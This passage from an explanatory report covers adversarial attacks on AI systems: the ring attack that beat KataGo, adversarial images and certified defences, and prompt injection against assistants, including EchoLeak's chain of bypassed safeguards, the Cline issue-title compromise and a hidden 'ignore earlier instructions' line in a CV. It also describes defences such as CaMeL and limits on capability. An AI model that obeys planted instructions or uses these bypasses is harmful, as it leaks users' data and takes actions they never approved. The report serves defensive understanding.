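where T is the number of generations, d is the effective number of dimensions and n is the smallest sample size. With 1,000 dimensions and a million examples, this minimum is only 0.0002 after ten generations, but 0.92 after 1,000. Actual damage can come much sooner, since the formula gives only a lower limit. Keeping even 1% real data changes the result.

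Other findings sound more pessimistic, partly because researchers define collapse differently. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, the second row of the table also counts as collapse, because its error variance is about 15 times that of the third row. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% model-written data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Keeping the original data can therefore prevent models from getting steadily worse, but the added model-written text may still be less useful than human writing.

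Developers also use model-written text on purpose, for example to train a small model to imitate a larger one. *SynthSentry* cites evidence that this can keep improving models when something checks the text, such as a program that verifies mathematical answers. But it notes that such remedies work only if the developer controls the process, knows which model wrote the text or has reliable labels. Someone who collects pages from the open web usually meets none of these conditions. Archives from before chatbots became common are safer, but they contain nothing about later events.

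## Why a champion-level Go program lost to weak play

An attacker who cannot plant anything in a model's training data can still look for adversarial inputs, which make the trained model fail. For example, KataGo, a free Go program that plays better than the best human professionals, lost almost every game to an opponent that plays like a beginner.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The program uses the network to search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each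 move.

### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary learned from its own moves in games against KataGo, whose weights stayed fixed. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could submit any position to that network but did not use its weights, and the adversary could make only legal moves.

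A program with random weights would lose every game to KataGo at full strength and learn little from the losses. The adversary therefore started by playing an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough.

The adversary first exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while KataGo was behind on points. This worked in 99.9% of games and took only 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training. After the researchers blocked it with a hand-written rule about passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

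They then repeated the training against the patched program, using about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and the new adversary learned to capture a huge group of KataGo's stones. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against unpatched KataGo searching 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays far above human level. When KataGo searched 10 million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games (95% interval about 58% to 84%).

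The same adversary loses to amateurs. A novice on the team beat it, and it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, in more than 2,300 games on KGS, a public Go server. It opens poorly and wins only if its opponent overlooks a trap that people see easily.

Game theorists call this kind of weakness exploitability. It measures how much better the most damaging opponent does against a player than it could do against perfect play. It is like the worst-case error from the start of the report, but with the worst opponent instead of the worst altered input. If draws are impossible and the players alternate colours, nobody can win more than half of their games against a perfect player. The attacker won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting was at least about 47 percentage points.

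A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and learned to win the same way without a computer's help. On the Go server KGS, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

### A blind spot for rings of stones

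The attacker first builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and closes in. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

More search reduces KataGo's mistakes but does not eliminate them. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made its decisive mistake at 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But an adversary trained against deeper search learned to set longer traps, in which the decisive mistake came about eight moves before the capture instead of six. In five positions from games that KataGo lost at a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

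KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network evaluates whether a group is safe using a local rule that fails on large groups. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The network might count eyes by passing information from each stone to its neighbours and adding up the eyes found in each direction. This would work for a line of stones, where an eye to the left and an eye to the right are different eyes. But in a ring, both directions can lead to the same eye, so the network would count it twice and treat a doomed group as safe. Nobody has shown that KataGo calculates exactly this, but Wang and colleagues found that removing a single stone, which broke the ring, sharply changed a few of the network's internal signals.

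Training by self-play may explain why the mistake survived. If both players wrongly evaluate rings as safe, neither tries to capture one, so the games contain no evidence of the error. In theory, some idealised forms of self-play approach perfect play, but practical versions do not guarantee it.

### New attacks on three defences

Since December 2022, Wu has started a small share of KataGo's training games from positions in which the ring attack is under way. The share was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested whether this defence and two of their own would hold against newly trained adversaries.

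One defence took nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The other defence used a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, which might favour a local rule, so the researchers trained a new program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table shows the results, including one from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

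| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Same version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same version | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, by the last adversary in the race | 65,536 | 42% |
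| Same program | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Same program | Same attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then cannot capture one in return, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. All the other attacks in the table use a ring. Its size or the stones inside it vary, but these differences make it no harder for a person to deal with. Each defence worked against the attacks used in training, but not reliably against variations of them.

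The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won 4% of games at 4,096 visits against the program from the arms race, while the original adversary won 97% against the original KataGo. Finding attacks during the race took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a way to produce many different attacks with less computing might eventually close the remaining gap in the defences.

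The transformer also lost, so convolutional networks are probably not the main cause. This suggests that self-play is, though the researchers do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes programs that learned to play a fighting game by training against a varied population of opponents, as Tseng and colleagues had recommended. These programs were harder to exploit than ones trained against a single built-in opponent. But a new opponent trained against each of them still learned to win more than half of its games, and people could beat them fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment.

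*GARIP* (2026) tests a way to stop self-play from going in circles, as when a program learns rock, then paper, then scissors, then rock again. The method ties a learning program to a running average of its earlier versions. It made programs harder to exploit in Connect Four and Othello, but not in a game where ordinary self-play did not go in circles. These programs are small and do not search ahead, so the result may not carry over to KataGo.

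Another approach is to prove whether a group can survive against every possible reply. A solver in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) does this. It keeps the search manageable by working out which part of the board matters and ignoring moves elsewhere. It solved 83 problems from a set on full-size boards, but each proof covers only one local fight.

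### How tiny changes add up

KataGo's attackers create board positions unlike those in normal games. In image recognition, an attacker can often change the answer by altering a picture so slightly that people notice nothing. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained this in 2014 with a linear model, a weighted sum of the inputs:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Suppose the model has 10,000 inputs, such as the brightness of each pixel, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.01 lowers the output the most by lowering every input with a positive weight and raising every input with a negative one. Each change lowers the output by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so all 10,000 together lower it by 1.0.

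If the direction of each change is random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical effect is 0.0001 × √10,000, or 0.01. The worst change is 100 times as powerful as a typical random one of the same size. With a million inputs, it would be 1,000 times as powerful. A tester who adds random noise to pictures will practically never find the worst change.

An attacker who has a deep network's weights can make a similar calculation. The attacker computes the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, then changes every pixel in the direction that raises the loss.

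But a deep network is approximately linear only for small changes to the picture, because the slopes change as the picture does. Developers who trained networks to resist single-step attacks found that attacks still worked if they took many small steps and recalculated the slopes each time.

The linear account also doesn't explain why such small effects matter to the answer. A small change reverses the answer only if the model relies on small differences. If pictures of cats and dogs differed by 0.2 in each of the 10,000 inputs, the model's average outputs for them would differ by 20, and a change of 1.0 in the output would hardly matter.

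### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that models rely on such differences because they are useful. Pictures contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that help to predict the label.

An extension of the linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose each input averages 0.005 in the direction of its weight for cats and 0.005 in the opposite direction for dogs, with random variation of 0.2. Any single input identifies the animal only 51% of the time. But the model's output averages 0.5 for cats and −0.5 for dogs, with a variation of 0.2, so the model is right 99.4% of the time. An attacker who changes every input by 0.01, a twentieth of its natural variation, can move the average output to −0.5 for cats and 0.5 for dogs, which reduces the model's accuracy to 0.6%.

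To test their theory, Ilyas and colleagues altered training pictures slightly so that one network would misclassify them, for instance mistaking a dog for a cat. They labelled each picture with the wrong answer and trained a new network on the results. The labels looked random to a person, yet the new network identified about 63% of ordinary, correctly labelled pictures in a ten-class test, where guessing gives 10%. It must have learned from faint patterns in the alterations, because nothing else in the pictures matched the labels.

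This also explains why a picture that fools one network often fools another. Networks that learned from similar data are likely to use the same faint patterns. But the theory doesn't cover every case. Preetum Nakkiran replied with adversarial pictures that fool a network, but a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Some adversarial inputs therefore seem to exploit plain mistakes.

KataGo's failure looks more like a mistake of that kind, because it misses a pattern that amateurs easily learn to see. Ilyas's networks, by contrast, use a pattern that people don't notice.

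### Adversarial training and its cost

The most successful general defence for image models is adversarial training, which looks for weights that keep the average loss small even after the worst permitted change to each example:

minimise over w the average of max L(f(x + δ), y), with δ in Δ,

where Δ is again the set of permitted changes. For each batch of pictures, the software takes several steps to find changes that raise the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed pictures. If it takes ten steps to find the changes, training needs about 11 times as much computing.

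*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks image models by their accuracy under a standard set of attacks. On CIFAR-10, a test with small photographs in ten classes, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the limit is 4. The table shows results from the May 2026 version.

| Test | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
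|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Most robust model listed | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, adversarial training | 64.0% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | Most robust model listed | 78.6% | 59.7% |

The two ResNet-50 rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same type of network. Adversarial training lowered its ordinary accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. The most robust models are much larger than the undefended models in the table, which probably helps explain why they appear to lose little or no accuracy. Ordinary training would probably make networks of that size more accurate too.

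The example with cats and dogs shows why making a model robust can reduce its ordinary accuracy. Suppose the pictures also contain one obvious feature, such as the shape of the ears, that identifies the animal 90% of the time and that small changes cannot alter. A model that uses only this feature is right 90% of the time with or without an attack. To become robust, a model that relies on the faint patterns has to stop using them, which lowers its ordinary accuracy by more than nine points. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go has no such conflict, because a perfect player would also do well against ordinary opponents.

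Progress has been slow. The best-known early version of adversarial training, from 2018, scores 44% under attack on CIFAR-10. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* gives a best score of 66% in late 2020, and the record rose by only about eight points in the next five and a half years. Four published defences on the 2020 list scored below 1.5%. Their inventors had tested them against attacks that were too weak. Current scores could also fall if somebody finds a better attack.

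A model trained to resist one kind of change can also remain vulnerable to another. In one of RobustBench's examples, an undefended model identified 74% of pictures with heavy artificial fog, while three models trained to resist small pixel changes identified between 22% and 39%. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of damage, such as blur and noise.

### Guarantees against every permitted change

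*Position* (2025) describes a cycle in which researchers publish a defence, others break it and someone proposes a new one. Certified robustness is meant to end this cycle by proving that no permitted change to the input can alter a particular answer.

For the linear model, the proof is simple. If the output is 0.6 and the sizes of the weights add up to 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, changing every input by less than 0.006 cannot bring the output down to zero. For a deep network, software can calculate the lowest and highest value that each internal number could take, layer by layer. The true values always lie within these limits, but the limits are often too wide. For example, x + (1 − x) is always 1, but if x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a program that handles the two parts separately finds only that the sum lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Over many layers, this error grows until the limits are too wide to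 prove anything.

Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by treating the network as a sealed box. The software adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each one and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the winning answer for a share p of all noisy copies, where p is more than half. No change smaller than

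R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can then alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average below which a share p of a bell curve lies, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The formula works because a change of size r shifts the noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, that lowers the winning share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R. In practice, the software estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.

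With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32 on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. An ordinary ImageNet picture has about 150,000 colour values, so a change of that size, spread evenly, moves each value by about a fifth of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. RobustBench's attacks allow up to four steps. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the formula in 2019 and could certify correct answers for 49% of ImageNet pictures against changes of size 0.5.

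Even a perfect certificate covers only the kinds of changes specified in its definition. A picture with a sticker on it, or one taken from another angle, is usually far outside the certified range. *Position* argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

The Go attack has worked outside experiments, although some people object that such attacks succeed only there, where the attacker can adjust individual pixels or query the model as often as they like. The expert on KGS had no special access to the bot he beat, and other players have used rings to beat FineArt, a closed-source program from the Chinese company Tencent. An attacker can therefore practise on a public program and use the result against a private one.

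Physical objects can also fool image models. In 2018, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. In video from a moving car, a classifier mistook it for a speed limit sign in about 85% of frames. The researchers had trained that classifier themselves, but a commercial camera system also misread a sign in 2020, when the security company McAfee tested Tesla cars from 2016. A short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign made the system read 85, and the cruise control began to speed up the car. Newer versions of the camera did not make this mistake.

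Outside image recognition, attackers often don't need to keep their changes small. In 2019, the security company Skylight Cyber examined an antivirus product from Cylance that used a model to recognise malicious programs. Text from a particular video game made the model much more likely to rate a program as safe. The researchers appended some of this text to 384 malicious programs, and the product then accepted nearly 90% of them as safe. The added text did not affect what the programs did, so attackers could add as much as they liked.

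Researchers found and reported all three weaknesses, so these cases show that such attacks can work on real objects and products, but not how often criminals use them. A sticker on one road sign affects only the cars that pass it. The antivirus trick was more dangerous because anyone could reuse it on new malware, against every customer, until the company changed its model.

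## Assistants that follow instructions hidden in what they read

An attacker can sometimes make a language model fail with an ordinary sentence. Many AI assistants read emails, web pages and documents for their users, and anyone who can write or edit one of these can put an instruction in it. If the assistant follows the instruction, the attack is called a prompt injection. Unlike data poisoning, it doesn't change the model's weights, so an attacker can use it long after training has ended.

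The harm depends on what the assistant can do. An assistant that only summarises web pages might produce a false summary, while one that can open a mailbox or make payments might leak data or lose money. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a shift from harmful output to harmful action. A 2026 report by Menlo, cited in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, found that 36% of consumers had already let AI agents into their email, 29% into their cloud storage and 20% into their financial accounts.

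### How one email could take data out of a company

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching their mailbox, files and chat history and adding the relevant passages to the model's input. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could use this search to steal data. They named the flaw EchoLeak (official identifier CVE-2025-32711).

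*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack that steals confidential information through Copilot. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions, and the employee doesn't have to open it. When the employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, Copilot's search retrieves the email along with confidential material. The model follows the instructions, picks out sensitive information and puts it into a web address in its answer. The employee's browser automatically requests that address, which sends the information to the attacker.

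Microsoft had safeguards at several points along this path. A classifier looked for hidden instructions in incoming text, other software removed outside links from answers, and the browser could load images only from approved sites. The researchers found a way past each one. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral, also describes the attack as a chain of bypasses. The attack could expose anything in Copilot's input at that moment, including earlier messages and retrieved files, but not files the search had not retrieved.

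Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and the flaw became public on June 11. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, according to the public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, mainly because that score did not count harm beyond Copilot itself.

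Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against a real company (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded "none" under exploitation. This conclusion rests largely on Microsoft's own checks. Employees would have had little chance of noticing an attack, because the researchers could stop Copilot from naming the malicious email as a source. Aim Security sold protection against such attacks and had a reason to stress the danger, but Microsoft's own severity score supports Aim's account.

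Willison (2025), a programmer who commented on the report under the same title, calls the method an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Blocking one route of attack can leave others open. After OpenAI blocked a similar leak in ChatGPT, a researcher at the security company Radware got around the fix, and OpenAI had to issue another in December 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

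### Attacks with real victims

In February 2026, a weakness of this kind led to unwanted software on other people's computers. Cline, which makes a programming agent, had set up an AI system to sort the problem reports that anyone can post on its GitHub page. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company's account, explains that the system used Claude and could run commands, so a stranger could put an instruction in a report's title and have Claude carry it out. The sorting system had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared stored files with the system that published new versions. An attacker could tamper with those files to reach the publishing credentials.

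Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness on January 1. Cline did nothing until he published his findings on February 9, then removed the sorter within 30 minutes. It also tried to cancel the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong one for npm, the public collection where users get the program. On February 17, someone used the credential that still worked to publish an altered version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's computer.

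Cline replaced the altered version after about eight hours. By then people had downloaded it roughly 4,000 times, according to a count by the company StepSecurity, cited in The Hacker News (2026). Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day, so at least some of these downloads reached working computers. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Rizwan says nobody took users' data. But the users had not agreed to install an agent with full access to their machines. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) states that the thief got the credential through an injected instruction. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have done this, but does not identify the thief or reproduce the instruction.

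OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes another attack that year, in which someone sent a message in Morse code on the social network X. Two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, responded by transferring cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000 out of a wallet. An AI system wrote the OECD's summary, so its details are less certain than those of the Cline case.

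Instructions aimed at AI systems are also appearing on ordinary websites. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports on searches for them by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Some of the instructions were pranks, such as telling an assistant to write like a bird. Others were meant to make it delete the user's files, reveal passwords for online services or send a payment. Google found 32% more malicious examples in February 2026 than in November 2025, but this increase does not show how many there were. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

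The instructions may even come from a company the user has chosen to deal with. In December 2026, a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning error messages with instructions for AI agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the messages asked for the user's login name, the address of the project's code and the agent's own instructions. Alibaba Cloud said it had been trying to detect automated abuse and would stop sending such prompts. The developer did not provide any of this information, and there is no sign that any other user's agent did. He verified that the messages came from Alibaba's real servers, so checking the sender's identity would not have protected him.

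### One stream of tokens

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C gives the example of a recruiter whose software asks a language model to judge whether a CV meets the requirements for a job, then adds the text of the CV. One applicant has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's text as one sequence of tokens.

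The model applies the same weights to the recruiter's text and the applicant's when it predicts the next token. Developers usually put special marker tokens around each part, but the markers are tokens too, and they affect the answer only as far as training has taught the model to use them.

Fine-tuning can teach a model to favour its owner's instructions. A developer collects example emails and web pages that contain planted instructions, and rewards the model for ignoring them. This makes the model less likely to follow similar instructions, but adds no rule against following them. If a model ignores 99% of the planted instructions in a test, an attacker can look for wording similar to that of the other 1%, much as KataGo's attackers looked for positions that it misjudged.

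A model also can't ignore every instruction in outside text, because a user may ask it to follow the installation guide on a web page or to send a customer the documents they asked for in an email. Whether it should follow an instruction depends on what the user wants, and an attacker can make a harmful request look like one the user would approve.

### Why the remedy for databases does not carry over

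Databases once had a similar problem. Suppose a shop's website finds a customer's orders by sending its database this command in the language SQL:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = 'Smith'`

If the website pastes whatever a visitor types into the command, the visitor can attack it through SQL injection, for example by typing `Smith' OR 'a' = 'a` instead of a name. The command then ends in `WHERE name = 'Smith' OR 'a' = 'a'`. Since "a" always equals "a", the condition is true for every order, and the visitor sees everyone's orders.

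The remedy is a parameterised query. The website sends `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = ?`, and the database works out the structure of the command before it reads the visitor's text, which it then treats only as a name to compare with those in its records. In the example, it would look for a customer whose name is literally "Smith' OR 'a' = 'a" and find nobody. This works for any text, so the developer doesn't have to predict what attackers will type.

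David C argues that a language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token and does not inherently distinguish data from instructions. Training, warnings and markers all try to add this distinction to a system that lacks it. He concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection, and that they should treat a model as "inherently confusable" and limit what it can do when someone misleads it. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language model.

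He is discussing current models, and he says only that a complete remedy may never come. Some researchers are trying to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model. *ASIDE* (Zverev and colleagues, 2025) changes the model's internal representation of tokens so that the same word is represented differently in data than in an instruction. This gives the model a dependable signal of which text is which. But the model still has to learn how to use this signal, whereas a database never runs a parameter as a command.

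David C also warns that attacks using hidden instructions could follow the same pattern as SQL injection. Attackers were using SQL injection in the 1990s, but these attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Companies are now at a similar stage in adding language models to most kinds of software.

### Attack rates and repeated attempts

A low success rate for one attempt can be misleading, because an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

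1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1%, the chance is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500. To keep it below 1% over 100 attempts, a developer would have to reduce p to about 0.01%.

Real attempts are not fully independent. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan. The table shows how often attackers succeeded within a given number of attempts.

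| Model, with reasoning on | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

If each attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of working, attackers would have succeeded within 100 attempts 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, probably because some situations in the test were much harder to exploit than others. For example, if each attempt had a 7% chance of working in two-thirds of the situations and no chance in the rest, the success rates within 1, 10 and 100 attempts would be 4.7%, 34% and 67%, close to the measured ones. A user in one of the vulnerable situations would then be almost certain to suffer a successful attack within 100 attempts.

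How often these attacks succeed also depends on what the model is doing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports a test in which the model operated a computer through its screen. With extended reasoning and no additional safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a separate test with coding tasks, no attack succeeded even with 200 attempts.

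Anthropic chose which of these results to publish. It has since replaced both models, so the figures may not describe its current ones. Success rates from different tests are hard to compare, because a stronger attacker succeeds more often against the same model.

An attacker can also try many targets instead of trying one repeatedly. If an email has a 1% chance of working at each company and the attacker sends it to 10,000 companies, it will work at 100 of them on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. But outside a laboratory, failed attempts may alert the victim. David C recommends recording what a model reads and which tools it tries to use, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get the wording right.

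Developers can make each attempt less likely to succeed by training the model, marking outside text or scanning it for suspicious instructions. But in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defences with attacks adapted to them, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most. New kinds of attack also keep appearing. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026.

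Detection can also come too late. TechRadar describes a test in which researchers at Salt Labs sent a disguised instruction to Manus, an AI agent with access to a Gmail account. Manus warned the account's owner about the email, but only after running the code inside. Manus's developer has since fixed the flaw.

### Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

Because a model may follow a planted instruction whatever its training, some researchers design the software around it so that following the instruction does little harm. One way is to use two models. Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the latest invoice from a printing company. The first model receives only this request and writes a plan to find the company's latest email, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. Ordinary software carries out the plan, using the second model, which has no tools, to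 read the email and return the amount and account number.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's mailbox to a stranger, the second model may be misled, but it cannot forward anything. The first model never receives the instruction, so the plan contains no such step.

The attacker can still supply a false account number. To prevent this, the software has to track where each piece of data came from. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), from Google and ETH Zurich, built a system called CaMeL that does so, and describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It attaches two labels to every value, one for its sources and one for the people who may see it. If the software calculates a value c from two others, a and b, the labels combine as follows:

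sources(c) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b)

readers(c) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b).

The new value's sources therefore include all the sources of the old values, and only people who could see both old values may see it. A summary that combines a stranger's email with a confidential contract counts as both untrustworthy and confidential.

Before the software uses a tool, it checks the labels against fixed rules. One rule might allow payments only to account numbers from the user or a list of saved contacts. If the number came from an email, the software refuses the payment or asks the user. In EchoLeak, the web address contained confidential company data, so a similar rule would have blocked the request to the attacker's server. As with a parameterised query, the wording of the attack doesn't affect the check.

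This protection makes the assistant somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks involving email, banking, travel and office chat, CaMeL completed 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL also typically used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each task slower and more expensive.

Tasks whose next step depends on outside text are the hardest to protect this way. If a user asks an assistant to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the first model cannot write a complete plan, because it is not allowed to read the email. The system can ask the user to approve each uncertain step, but users who get too many requests may start approving them without reading them, just as hospital staff come to ignore sepsis alerts.

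The guarantee also covers only actions, and it holds only if somebody has written the right rules. An attacker can still make the second model return a false summary, and a user who trusts that summary may then take a harmful action themselves.

Simpler designs suit narrower jobs, and *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes several. The recruiter's software, for example, could process each CV in a separate run and accept nothing from the model except a score from 0 to 10. An applicant who hid an instruction in their CV could then raise their own score, but could not lower anyone else's or make the software send an email. The recruiter would lose the model's written comments and its direct comparisons between candidates.

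### Removing private data, outside text or a way out

Another defence is to remove a whole capability from the assistant. An attacker can steal data through an assistant only if it has access to private data, reads text that an attacker could have written and has a way to send data out, so removing any one of these prevents the theft. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Copilot had all three when it processed the malicious email.

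| What the developer removes | Example | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The assistant researches a subject on the web but cannot open the user's mail or files | Answers that draw on the user's own documents |
| Outside text | The assistant searches only documents written by trusted employees | Help with incoming mail and web pages |
| A way to send data out | The assistant reads mail and files but cannot send messages or load web addresses | Automatic replies, bookings and payments |

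How much these restrictions limit an assistant depends on its job. A company that wants an assistant to answer questions about its staff handbook loses little by excluding outside text. An assistant that manages a mailbox is much harder to protect, because the mailbox contains private messages, strangers can write to it and the assistant can send replies from it. The developer could let the assistant write drafts and have the user send them, but the user would have to read each draft carefully enough to notice stolen data in it.

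Developers can also overlook a way for data to leave the system. Copilot could not email the attacker, but the browser's request for a web address carried data to the attacker. To prevent outside communication, developers therefore have to block every automatic request to an outside server, including requests for pictures and link previews.

Even a complete block on outgoing data does not stop every attack. A planted instruction to delete files or make a fraudulent payment can work on any assistant able to do those things, even one that has no access to private data and cannot send data out. David C recommends a broader rule that a model should have no more privileges, while it is processing text from someone, than that person has. The rule came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

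Under this rule, Cline's sorter could not have run commands while reading a report from a stranger, because strangers have no right to run commands on Cline's computers. Cline has removed the sorter and says that any future automation of this kind will only be able to read. The rule is more awkward for a personal assistant. If a stranger emailed to propose a meeting, the assistant could not check its owner's calendar for a free time, because the stranger has no right to see it. The owner would have to approve the search, and for many people the point of having an assistant is to avoid such interruptions.
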